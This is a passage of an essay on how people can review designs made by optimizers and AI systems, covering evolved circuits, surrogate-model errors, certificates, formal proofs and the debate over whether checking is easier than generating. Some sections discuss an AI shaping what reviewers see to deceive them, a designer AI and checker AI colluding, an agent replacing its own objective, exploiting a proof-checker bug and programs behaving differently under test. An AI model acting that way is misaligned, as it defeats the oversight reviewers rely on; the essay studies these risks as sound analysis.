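Limits can also expose mistakes. Miller and Monticone (2026), in *Fundamental limits in photonics and electromagnetics*, argue that no finite, passive object made of ordinary materials can be perfectly invisible across a continuous band of frequencies. A reviewer can therefore reject a simulation that shows such an object without studying the object's shape. The reviewer needs to understand the problem well, but not the proposed solution. The reviewer also has to know what each limit assumes, because a device with its own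 power supply, for example, can get around some of them.

Simulation can also partly test a design's tolerance to errors. Before making their cavity, Shibata and colleagues simulated 100 copies with random errors of about 0.4 nanometres in the size and position of the holes. These errors did no more harm than in a different, well-established type of cavity. But changing the average hole radius by 2 nanometres cut the theoretical Q to a third. *Inverse-Designed High-Q and Small-Mode-Volume Silicon Nitride Photonic Crystal Cavities* (2026) reports a similar check on a cavity in another material. That cavity kept a high Q when the holes were about 15 nanometres too wide or too narrow. Neither check required an explanation of the hole pattern.

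But Shibata and colleagues also asked why the radius mattered so much. They concluded that the adjusted holes make the escaping waves cancel one another, and that a wrong radius spoils the cancellation. The effect should be worst in cavities that a search has improved the most. Their cavity, improved about 4,000-fold, was more sensitive to the radius than one improved 80-fold. Two cavities are weak evidence for a rule, but the comparison gives reviewers a reason to check the hole radius carefully in the next one.

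### Reviewing chips that match no known pattern

Optics researchers mostly study devices they build themselves, but chip companies have to approve designs that cost far more and that nobody can patch after manufacture. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), engineers at Meta and academics at New York University and Stanford, write in the position paper *Academia x Industry* that reviewers of human-designed circuits, too, trace the rationale and compare the design with known types, using patterns they have learned to recognize over the years.

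When an AI system is rewarded only for correct function, or for speed, low power and small area, nothing steers it toward familiar patterns. Lee and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the system may find circuits that no engineer would have thought of. But when a correct circuit follows no recognizable pattern, reviewers' usual methods stop working and the circuit becomes harder to trust. Lee and colleagues suggest that designers learn to write more comprehensive checks, aimed at unfamiliar kinds of failure, and to provide summaries that explain and justify what the AI did. People who rely on measured performance would welcome the checks. The summaries are a concession to people who want to understand a design before trusting it, and are useful only if they are accurate.

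Chips are easier to check than most products. Engineers can prove mathematically that two versions of a circuit compute the same thing, and sign-off checks on timing and manufacturing rules either pass or fail. But some decisions require judgment, such as whether a timing margin is reasonable, whether to waive a rule violation, or whether the tests cover enough unusual cases. Lee and colleagues point out that much of this judgment exists only in engineers' heads. If an engineer leaves before anyone writes it down, an AI system may violate an assumption that the remaining engineers don't know about.

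They also worry that people will stop acquiring the judgment in the first place. Students and designers sometimes cannot explain why an AI-generated solution works, and someone who has never struggled with a design decision will find it hard to tell whether an AI made it well. They suggest that universities base 80–90% of a course grade on supervised exams without devices. This argument for understanding concerns reviewers' general competence, so it would hold even if nobody could ever explain a particular AI-made circuit.

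Lee and colleagues' most practical warning is about AI writing both a design and its tests, which they report now happens in many cases. Chip and software developers have long kept these two jobs separate. Suppose a specification requires a counter to stop at its maximum, and an AI system misreads this and builds a counter that restarts from zero. If the same system writes the test from the same misreading, the test will check for zero and the circuit will pass. A person who wrote the test independently would probably catch the error without needing to know how the circuit works inside. Lee and colleagues don't say how often such errors get through, but separating the two jobs costs much less than making a faulty chip.

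### Safer approval or easier improvement

Both device examples from Lalanne and Miller end with a better device, and neither involves anyone who has to approve a design. They show that understanding makes designs easier to improve, though a large search can still produce better designs than understanding does. Lee and colleagues discuss approval, but they argue from experience and don't compare reviewers who understood a circuit with reviewers who didn't.

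The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 makes a stronger case for caution in approving designs. The shuttle broke up after a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded such seals on earlier flights, and NASA's managers had taken the safe landings of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the design did not allow for any erosion. The seals were therefore behaving in a way that nobody thoroughly understood, and they could behave worse on the next flight.

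The earlier flights had passed when judged by measured performance. People could recognize the erosion as a warning only because they knew how the joint was supposed to work. Nobody has that knowledge of an opaque design. If a technician found that one square of the microwave filter ran warm, nobody could say whether that was normal.

The same joint also shows how an explanation can mislead. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had a theory of how the joint would behave when the rocket's pressure rose. Laboratory tests in 1977 showed that the theory was wrong, because a gap opened when the company had assumed the opposite. Anyone who had approved the joint because of the theory would have been mistaken. Two NASA engineers urged a redesign, but the agency rejected their advice.

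A faulty explanation probably does more harm in approval than in design. Noda's group followed a disputed rule and still built better cavities, because it measured each one and would have noticed if the rule had failed. A reviewer who accepts a faulty explanation may decide to skip the test that would have revealed the fault. Reviewers can guard against this by asking the designer to predict something not yet measured from the explanation, as Sauvan and colleagues did for the cavity with four missing holes, and then measuring it.

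## The view that people cannot check a more capable designer, and the reply

Reviewers who rely on measurement and reviewers who want to understand a design both assume that people can judge it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this assumption fails once the designer is much more capable than the people reviewing its work.

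The essay is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could outdo people at nearly everything, and not about antennas or brackets. Yudkowsky expects such an AI to kill everyone unless its makers get its goals right on the first dangerous attempt. Some people hope to avoid this by having the AI only propose plans and designs, and carrying out the ones that pass human review. He argues against that hope from three premises:

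1. A more capable designer searches options that people don't consider, so they cannot go through the possibilities themselves.
2. Its designs take effect in a world that people know only in part, so they cannot trace all the consequences.
3. A design that people could not have produced relies on something they don't know. If they could foresee all its effects, the designer would have to be weaker than they are in that field.

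He concludes that people cannot tell by inspecting a design whether its consequences will be good, so no output would be both powerful enough to "safely save the world" and safe to use because people had checked it.

He gives the example of an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. The machine heats a gas by compressing it, releases the heat outdoors, and then cools the gas by letting it expand. Someone from that time could study an accurate drawing of every pipe and valve and still not see why cold air comes out, because the design depends on physical laws that nobody knew then.

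But they could switch it on and feel the cold, which would satisfy a reviewer who relies on measured performance. This kind of test misses effects that nobody thinks to measure. From about 1930, manufacturers filled refrigerators, and later air conditioners, with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed ideal because they don't burn and are barely poisonous. Chemists realized only in 1974 that these gases destroy the ozone layer. Because the engineers understood their machines well, this is good evidence for the second premise, and it shows that the problem can arise without a superhuman designer.

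The first premise already holds for quite simple programs. Nobody could go through the $2^{169}$ possible layouts of the microwave filter. Checking the chosen one was still easy, because physicists know the relevant equations and an instrument can sweep all the frequencies that matter. So the conclusion depends mostly on the other two premises.

The third seems too strong as a general rule. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out. An answer can therefore be far beyond what people could find and still be easy for them to check. Yudkowsky could reply that he means all the effects of an action in the world, and that a pair of primes has hardly any. The question is then how many useful designs are like the primes rather than the refrigerant.

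### Whether checking is easier than making

Many people think that checking a solution is nearly always easier than producing one. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

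John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, traces the intuition that checking is easier than making to the P versus NP question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, which would mean that some answers are much easier to check than to find. But NP includes only problems whose answers are easy to check, so Wentworth writes that the most that follows is that checking is easier than making for problems of that kind.

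He gives an example in which checking is harder than making. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can correctly determine, for every program someone else might write, whether it will stop.

A commenter under the post suggested a better example with small numbers. Suppose the task is to produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes. The maker picks 53 and 61 and needs one multiplication to get 3233. A reviewer who receives only 3233 has to look for its factors, and the obvious way is to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first 15 primes fail, and the sixteenth, 53, goes in exactly 61 times.

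If the maker delivers "3233 = 53 × 61" instead, the reviewer does one multiplication and then confirms that 53 and 61 are prime, which takes four small divisions each. This saves a little work here and an enormous amount for large numbers, since computers can test a 1,000-digit number for primality quickly but cannot factor a product of two such primes. The pair of factors is a *certificate*, extra information delivered with a design to make its correctness easy to check. The reviewer's work was hard only because the maker, who already had the factors, left them out.

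Other commenters thought that Wentworth had changed the meaning of "generating". In the usual slogan, it means solving a problem that someone else has set, but in his example it means making up any object that has the required property. If the reviewer knows the problem, checking an answer never has to be harder than solving it, because the reviewer can ignore the answer and solve the problem from scratch. But this doesn't help a reviewer who could not have solved the problem.

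Design review involves both situations. Checking a filter against a target frequency response is easy. Checking that a design is safe in every condition of use is more like Wentworth's case. An engineer can make a safe footbridge by using thick beams in a standard arrangement, staying within the small set of bridges that engineers know to be safe. Deciding whether an unfamiliar, very light footbridge is safe is much harder. Nothing keeps an optimizer within the familiar set unless somebody writes that into its constraints.

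### Rejecting whatever is not clearly good

The main reply in the thread is that some things are easier to make than to check, but this probably doesn't matter much when people delegate work. For example, anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. Checking whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". But the customer can avoid the question by asking for a taller pile.

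The same approach works for programs that must stop. A program without loops or recursive calls always stops, so a reviewer could accept only programs of that kind. This rule would reject many other programs that also stop, but it would never accept one that doesn't. Similarly, many websites let visitors format text only with a few simple marks, because telling harmless HTML from harmful HTML is hard.

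If reviewers had applied the rule to physical designs and accepted only those that looked right on inspection, they would have rejected the microwave filter and most of the designs that make optimizers worth using. To avoid this, they would have to let other evidence, such as measurements or certificates, count towards a design being clearly good.

The reply also covers faults that reviewers overlook, because other AI systems could search for them while people judge what they find. Finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but checking a correct report of one is usually easy, and if the report is hard to follow, its author can demonstrate the attack. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, describes the same plan in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people would struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a language model but would find it much easier to decide whether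 a particular bug that a second model points out is real.

For an optimized bracket, the second system might report that the part buckles under a certain sideways load. The reviewer could check this with one simulation, without having thought of the load or knowing why the bracket has its shape. The commenter added that laypeople can fairly quickly recognize even faults that programmers have hidden on purpose, once someone points them out. Experiments are needed to measure how much such critics help reviewers in practice.

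### Showing that no faults remain

Reviewers who confirm one fault learn little about whether there are others. Another participant in the thread described a loop in which an AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI reports the next one. When the reports stop, the reviewers don't know whether the design is sound or the AI just can't find the remaining faults. In *The verification asymmetry*, Hamidreza Saghir (2026) thinks this explains where AI agents succeed in computer security. An attacker can show that a bug exists with one example, but a defender needs to show that all the bugs are gone, which Saghir thinks nobody can check.

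Wentworth's side also argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If missing a mistake carried a death sentence, they said, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The optimistic commenter answered that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under that threat either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

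I think both are right, about different situations. A meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough when people can survive a miss and try again. After the first evolved antenna turned out to be useless in the new orbit, its makers produced another within a month. Yudkowsky is writing about a case in which people can't try again, and he says that with a hundred years and unlimited retries they would probably work out how to build such an AI safely. Someone could accept his whole argument and still be relaxed about optimized brackets, though perhaps less so about a bracket design used on every aircraft in a fleet.

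The dispute is also hard to settle by pointing to past successes, because if faulty designs regularly passed review and nobody ever found out, the record would look the same as if review worked. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, suspects that if he closely researched any one of the things in his house, he would usually find that it was worse than it needed to be in some way he had never noticed. He thinks manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers can't see.

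Wentworth and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, have argued about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These units blow hot air outdoors, and because they draw that air from the room, warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A buyer who holds a hand in front of the vent feels only the cold air. Wentworth thinks Christiano believes that checking solutions is generally easy, and he attributes most of their disagreements about AI to that belief.

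Several people who responded to that post thought Wentworth was setting the wrong standard. A buyer doesn't need to know every way in which a fridge could be better, only whether buying it beats the alternatives, and people benefit greatly from things they could never have made. One commenter said that when they researched popular products, they mostly found clever features they hadn't noticed. These replies work well for purchases, where a bad choice is easy to recover from, but they are weaker for a reviewer, whose job is to stop the rare design that does serious harm.

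The commenter who defended delegation proposed looking for unnoticed failures by asking how long people need to confirm a fault after someone has shown it to them. If some faults took a thousand hours to confirm, others should take ten or a hundred, and people would have come across these. Software is a good place to look, because running the program eventually shows who was right. The commenter had not seen examples that needed much time or expertise. That is some evidence for the optimistic side, but it comes from a field with unusually clear answers. Wentworth gives an example where people may not learn the cause even after a failure. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that nobody can test in advance, and the product fails if any part is wrong. When it fails, the worker who made one of the connectors still doesn't know whether the connector was at fault.

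### Certificates that cover every case

Saghir's claim that nobody can check whether all the bugs are gone is too pessimistic in one respect, because some statements about every possible case have short certificates. Suppose a program chooses amounts $x$ and $y$ of two materials to maximize the score $5x + 4y$, with a cost limit of $6x + 4y \le 24$ and a weight limit of $x + 2y \le 6$. The program returns $x = 3$ and $y = 1.5$, which meets both limits and scores 21, along with the claim that no other mixture scores higher.

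There are infinitely many other mixtures, so the reviewer can't try them all. But the program can also supply two numbers, ¾ and ½. Multiplying the cost limit by the first and the weight limit by the second, and adding the results, gives

$$\tfrac{3}{4}(6x+4y) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x+2y) \;=\; 5x+4y \;\le\; 18 + 3 \;=\; 21 .$$

This holds for every mixture within the limits, so none can score above 21. The reviewer can check this with a minute of arithmetic, without knowing how the program found the mixture or the two numbers. The limit $D$ that Chao and colleagues compute for optical devices also applies to every possible structure.

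A formal proof about a computer program does the same job on a larger scale. Engineers write down exactly what the program must do, and a proof shows that it does so for every input. A small program called a proof checker can confirm each step. Chip companies routinely use related methods. *LLM verification* (2025) recommends asking a language model to accompany its answer with a proof in Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, then running the checker. A reviewer could then accept a program without reading it.

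Checking a proof does not establish that it proves the right statement. A University of Cambridge lecture on AI-written software warns that a proof shows only that code matches its specification, which may itself be wrong. It adds that properties such as usability or security against unknown attacks are difficult or impossible to write down formally. In the example above, the certificate would still be valid if the two materials corroded each other. Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He could check every step and still not know whether to believe it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right.

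This disagreement long predates modern AI. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that proofs would never do for software what they do for mathematics, partly because real specifications are so complex and real programs keep changing. *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a reply in the same journal, credited them with some excellent observations but argued that they had drawn the wrong conclusions by presenting a choice between sensible engineers who ignore proofs and naive enthusiasts who expect everything from them. Automation has weakened the objection about change, because a system that alters a program can also produce a new proof. It has helped much less with writing down what people want.

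### Designers with no aims and designers with aims

The optimizers that shaped the microwave filter and the Space Technology 5 antenna had no aims. A genetic algorithm keeps the designs that score well. It has no representation of reviewers and does not deliberately hide anything from them.

The results of such an optimizer can still mislead people, because the search tends to find the layouts that the surrogate model overrates. Reviewers can deal with this by running a test that was not part of the search, since the search could not exploit that test's errors.

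Suppose a part fails in 5% of its operating conditions, and reviewers test it in 60 conditions picked at random. The chance that they miss the fault is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. This is true however the part works and wherever it came from, as long as the reviewers pick the conditions at random. But the test doesn't cover conditions missing from the list they picked from, and it would almost certainly miss a fault that appears in one condition in a million.

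Checking is harder when the designer wants its work to pass. Yudkowsky argues that an AI which understands its situation can choose what people see in order to deceive them, including about how capable it is. Good test results would then be weaker evidence, because the AI might have anticipated the tests. Wentworth's side of the thread thought checking was hardest in this case, because the reviewer's method has to work for every submission, including ones meant to defeat it. The rule of sending back whatever is not clearly good also becomes less reliable, because the designer may be looking for work that seems clearly good but isn't.

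Even certificates need more care. The factors of 3233 would be just as convincing from a liar, because arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But a proof checker is a program and may have bugs. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Lean's developers did not originally design it to keep out malicious agents. The paper's two authors have bet $256 against each other on whether an AI model will get a proof past the checks illegitimately, for instance by exploiting a bug in Lean.

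Most engineering optimizers today are clearly in the same category as the genetic algorithm. AI agents that write code and plan their own experiments are harder to classify. The agent in the study by Kharel and colleagues replaced its own objective halfway through a design run. Reviewers would want to know about that change whether or not anything like an intention was behind it.

### Whether the checking AI is on the reviewers' side

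One practical argument for using AI systems to find faults in other systems' designs does not depend on superhuman ability. Martin Monperrus, who studies software engineering, argues that human code review succeeded because writers and reviewers worked at about the same speed. No developer writes ten thousand meaningful lines a day, but an AI system can, and its mistakes tend to look plausible. He concludes that the only stable arrangement is for AI to both write and review the code.

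Yudkowsky doubts that an AI reviewer would stay on the side of the people using it. He thinks sufficiently capable AIs could predict one another's behaviour by reasoning about one another's code, and so could make deals without people noticing. In his example, an AI that secretly wants only to make staples designs a machine, and an AI that secretly wants only paperclips checks the design. The designer could commit itself to sharing the proceeds with any checker that approved the design. He says AIs of merely human ability could not do this, so the example doesn't describe today's systems, and nobody knows whether more capable ones would behave this way.

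Even without a bargain between them, two copies of the same model are likely to misread a specification in the same way, as in Lee and colleagues' example of the counter that restarts from zero. Using models from different companies might help, but they may share many mistakes if they learned from much the same text.

Reviewers can still learn a lot from an AI they don't trust. A false fault report wastes some of their time, but they can confirm a real fault whatever the AI's motives. The danger arises only when the AI reports no faults, because reviewers then have to trust it. One participant in the thread under Wentworth's post asked whether people could succeed using AI whose fault reports they can check but whose all-clear they can't trust, but the optimistic commenter had already left the discussion.

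Reviewers could partly answer this by putting 20 known faults into a design and counting how many the AI reports. A later report of no faults in an ordinary design is much stronger evidence that the design is sound if the AI found 18 of the planted faults than if it found 6. But reviewers can plant only the kinds of faults they have thought of, and Yudkowsky's argument is about faults they haven't thought of.

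## What tests miss when nobody knows why a design works

Even a simple algorithm can produce a fault that nobody has thought of. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that a genetic algorithm designed at the University of Sussex. The circuit passed its tests perfectly, but it relied on physical effects that Thompson had not planned and could not fully identify afterwards. A reviewer who relied on measured performance would have approved it. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on how often designs pass their tests because of something that nobody knew to vary.

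### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small identical cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset. The chip had 64 by 64 cells, and the experiment used a 10 by 10 corner. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of the 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours.

The circuit had to tell apart two square waves, one of 1 kilohertz and one of 10 kilohertz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, because the circuit can count clock ticks during each cycle, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells could not do the task.

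The algorithm started from 50 random strings. For each one, a desktop computer set up the circuit on the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. The cells are built to act as logic gates, but their transistors behave that way only if designers follow certain rules, which the score did not require. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time.

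Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. About half of the circuit had no connections through which it could affect the output. A program also held cells at fixed values, keeping each change that did no harm, until only 32 necessary cells remained. Some of these 32 had no path to the output either. Fixing the value of one of them severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. A reviewer with the connection diagram would have judged them unused.

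The circuit also made small errors when the chip got warmer or cooler than it had been during the search. The chip's case had then been at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the faster tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he opened the laboratory windows and cooled it to 23.5 °C, an ordinary room temperature, the output for the slower tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts.

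Thompson also loaded the final 50 circuits into a different area of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another of the 50 came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same model.

### How much the later analysis explained

By 1999 Thompson and a colleague could explain most of the circuit. When the input goes high, the circuit's feedback loops all settle into a fixed state within a few tens of nanoseconds. They stay there for the rest of the pulse, which lasts 0.5 milliseconds for the slow tone and 0.05 milliseconds for the fast one. Within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output takes the value that matches the pulse's length. So something on the chip must record how long the pulse lasted, but they could find no activity during the pulse, even after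 measuring the power consumption, routing internal signals out of the chip, and building a detector for very short stray pulses. A simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips.

The researchers worked out what happens after the pulse. One group of cells starts to oscillate in a way that depends on its length, and the other cells turn that difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie beside the paths of these signals and affect their timing. But the researchers never found out how the chip records the pulse's length. They guessed that charge slowly builds up or leaks away somewhere in the silicon. In *The Evolved Radio*, Bird and Layzell also say only that the mechanism was "possibly parasitic capacitance", an unintended ability of the chip's structure to store charge.

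A circuit with feedback loops can work normally for a long time and then permanently change its behaviour, and no test of practical length would rule that out. The researchers' partial explanation showed that the input resets this circuit in every cycle, so they judged such a change highly unlikely.

But Thompson found the sensitivity to temperature and position by measurement, years before anyone had explained much of the circuit. He knew what to look for because a circuit without a clock can keep time only through the physical properties of its components, which vary with temperature and from chip to chip. To choose the right tests, he had to understand what kind of circuit it was, but not how this particular one worked.

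### A circuit that became a radio

Bird and Layzell describe circuits that depended on things outside the circuit. Layzell wanted a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, without the capacitor engineers usually use to set the frequency. The algorithm could connect 10 transistors through a board of programmable switches. Of 20 runs, 10 produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

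Some other circuits scored well without oscillating properly. The score partly rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise, because the search had never got started without such a reward in earlier trials. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with the copper tracks on the board serving as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over each 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Looking at the output on an oscilloscope revealed the problem.

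The circuits in some earlier experiments used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and failed when Layzell unplugged it, so testing them with the oscilloscope would not have exposed the problem. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. After Layzell reloaded such a circuit, it worked with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the board's switches in the original order. Replacing the transistors in one typical oscillator with others of the same type changed its frequency by as much as 30%.

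These experiments are more than 20 years old, but newer chips show similar effects. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a cheap modern chip and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, and then the output dropped to zero until the chip cooled. A simple oscillator they had made by hand, by connecting the cells in sequence, ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of one another. The comparison is small, and it is not quite fair because the evolved oscillator was unsteady even on its original chip.

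Thompson explains why human designers rarely produce circuits like these. Nobody can keep track of every interaction between the pieces of metal and silicon, so designers divide a circuit into small parts, restrict how the parts may affect one another, and build up from there. These rules keep design manageable, but they also make it unlikely that a circuit will depend on a cell it isn't connected to. Bird and Layzell point out that constraining the search would make circuits easier to understand but would give up any advantage of unconventional designs. Thompson's circuit did its job with 32 cells, which he thought was far fewer than a human designer would have needed.

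### Errors in simulators

Most optimizers work with simulations, where nearby equipment can't interfere, but simulators have errors of their own. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms.

In 1997 the researcher Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, which made Feldt suspicious. The score penalized large forces on the aircraft, but some forces were too large for the simulator to store, so it recorded them as zero. The top-scoring controllers would have stopped a real aircraft with enormous force.

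In another project, physicists used a search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their energy model, but the search found another physically impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated swimming creatures, found that some reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts, because rounding errors in the simulator added energy during fast movements.

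People caught these errors because the results were absurd. A design that got 5% of its performance from a simulator's error would look like any other good design until somebody used a better simulator or measured a real sample.

Charles Ofria wanted to remove every mutation that made small self-copying programs copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system measured the program's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds still rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received them. After Ofria randomized the inputs, the programs that spread used their faster method only part of the time. A program that used it half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

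Nothing in these programs represented a test or a reviewer. The ones that behaved differently under test spread because the test deleted the others. So if the same test repeatedly determines which designs survive, selection can produce something that looks like deception, even without a designer that has aims.

### How a search finds a surrogate's mistakes

A surrogate model is usually less accurate than a full simulator. Suppose that 1,000 candidates all have a true score of 70, and that a surrogate scores them with independent random errors of typically 3 points. Its scores are right on average, but the search picks the highest one, which is usually about 80 even though that candidate's true score is 70. The overestimate is often larger in a real search, because the search also drifts away from the surrogate's training data.

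In *HFORD*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), who design coils and transformers for radio chips, use the term "optimization illusion" for cases where the surrogate predicts that a design meets its target almost exactly but an accurate simulation shows a large miss. This can happen even when the surrogate did well on examples held back from its training.

Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, measured how often a search guided by a surrogate model finds designs that work. They designed surfaces patterned with small metal squares that block some radio frequencies and let others through. Their surrogate was a neural network trained on simulations of 10,000 random patterns, which took about two months to run. They ran the search 100 times for each of two targets, a surface that blocks one band of frequencies and a surface that passes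 one band. A run succeeded if an accurate solver confirmed that the pattern's response was within 0.1 of the target on average.

By the surrogate's predictions, most runs came within 0.05. The accurate solver confirmed success in 10% of the runs for the blocking surface and in none of the runs for the passing surface. The group then tried other ways of running the search:

| How the search scored candidates | Blocking surface | Passing surface | Time per run |
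|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate only, with all candidates drawn towards the best so far | 10% | 0% | 35 seconds |
| Surrogate only, with each candidate following its own best | 28% | 99% | 36 seconds |
| Surrogate, plus one accurate simulation per round | 45–52% | 100% | 158–444 seconds |
| Accurate simulation of every candidate | 79% | 100% | 1,419 seconds |

The ordinary version did so badly because a single overrated pattern could attract all the other candidates and hold them there. The group thinks the surrogate was also biased towards predicting a passing response, which was common in its training data.

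In one version with occasional accurate simulations, Xue and colleagues used a law of physics to find the patterns where the surrogate was unreliable. Electric fields must match on both sides of the surface, so the reflected and transmitted signals must satisfy a fixed relation. A prediction that breaks this relation must contain an error. Like a physical limit, this check requires an engineer to understand electromagnetism but not the pattern.

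People working on other problems take similar precautions. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) says the main risk of using a surrogate to train a pulse-designing program is that the program will exploit the surrogate's errors, and adds penalties that filter out implausible pulses. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) describes a method that uses the surrogate only to suggest a direction of change and the simulator to choose the edits.

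The final design needs an accurate simulation or a measurement anyway, so the surrogate model's errors mostly waste the designers' time. They can mislead reviewers only if the reviewers' evidence comes from the same surrogate that guided the search.

### Why optimized structures can be fragile

Structural engineers knew long before machine learning that an optimized design can be unusually sensitive to small flaws. Thin-walled structures under compression can fail by buckling, a sudden sideways bending. Warner Koiter, a Dutch engineer, showed in a doctoral thesis in 1945 that tiny errors of shape can greatly reduce the load at which some structures buckle. For the most sensitive kind, the law for small errors is

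$$\frac{P}{P_0} \approx 1 - c\,\delta^{1/2}.$$

Here $P_0$ is the buckling load of a perfectly shaped structure and $P$ that of the real one. The size of the shape error, as a fraction of the wall's thickness, is $\delta$, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the structure. (For a somewhat less sensitive kind, the power is 2/3.)

Because of the square root, even a very small error greatly reduces the buckling load. If $c$ is 1, an error of 1% of the wall's thickness reduces the load by 10%, since $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, and an error of 4% reduces it by 20%. A carefully made prototype with a 1% error would pass a test at 85% of the ideal load, but mass-produced copies with 4% errors would fail it.

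Optimization tends to produce structures that are sensitive to small errors. A thin panel with ribs, for example, can buckle as a whole or only in the sheet between the ribs. In a cautious design, one kind of buckling occurs at a much lower load than the other. An optimizer that minimizes weight removes material wherever there is strength to spare, until both kinds occur at about the same load. They can then reinforce each other, so the panel becomes sensitive to small errors that it would have tolerated with either kind alone.

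Ribbed panels can be fragile even though engineers understand them well. Because they understand the panels, engineers know to measure their shape closely. They would have no such guidance for a part they could not explain.

### What 300 passes show

Suppose a part fails in a fraction $p$ of its uses. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 300, this is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, or just under 5%. So after 300 tests with no failures, reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After $n$ tests with no failures, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so showing at the same confidence that a part fails less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million tests with no failures.

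The limit applies only to conditions like those tested. Thompson's circuit could have passed 300 tests at 31 °C, and another 3,000 at that temperature would not have shown whether it worked at 43 °C.

Reviewers also have to count how many copies of a design were tested, separately from how many tests were run. Three hundred tests on one chip amount to a single test of whether the design works on other chips. If a circuit worked on ten fresh chips chosen at random, reviewers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it works on at least 74% of chips, because $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$.

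Testing is conclusive if it can cover every case. In one anecdote from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, an algorithm produced a set of rules for routing signals that seemed too small to work. The experimenters tried every possible input, and the rules handled all of them correctly. They worked because they relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. The exhaustive test established that the rules worked in that software, but it could not have shown whether they would still work in a new version with a different order.

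### Varying the conditions on purpose

People who rely on measured performance can answer that the Sussex experiments varied the test conditions too little. *Robust optimization* tests each candidate under many variations, such as different temperatures or manufacturing errors, and scores it by its average or worst result. The group that evolved the Space Technology 5 antenna did this by varying the bends at the joints and the wire thickness, and the antenna worked in orbit.

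Thompson proposed the same remedy for circuits, which was to test every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, each held at a different temperature, and to vary the supply voltage. The chips could work in parallel, so this would not slow the search. Whitley and colleagues write that Thompson later created such a controlled environment and called it the "Evolvatron". Reviewers would still need other chips for their own tests, because a circuit evolved on ten chips may depend on something those ten have in common.

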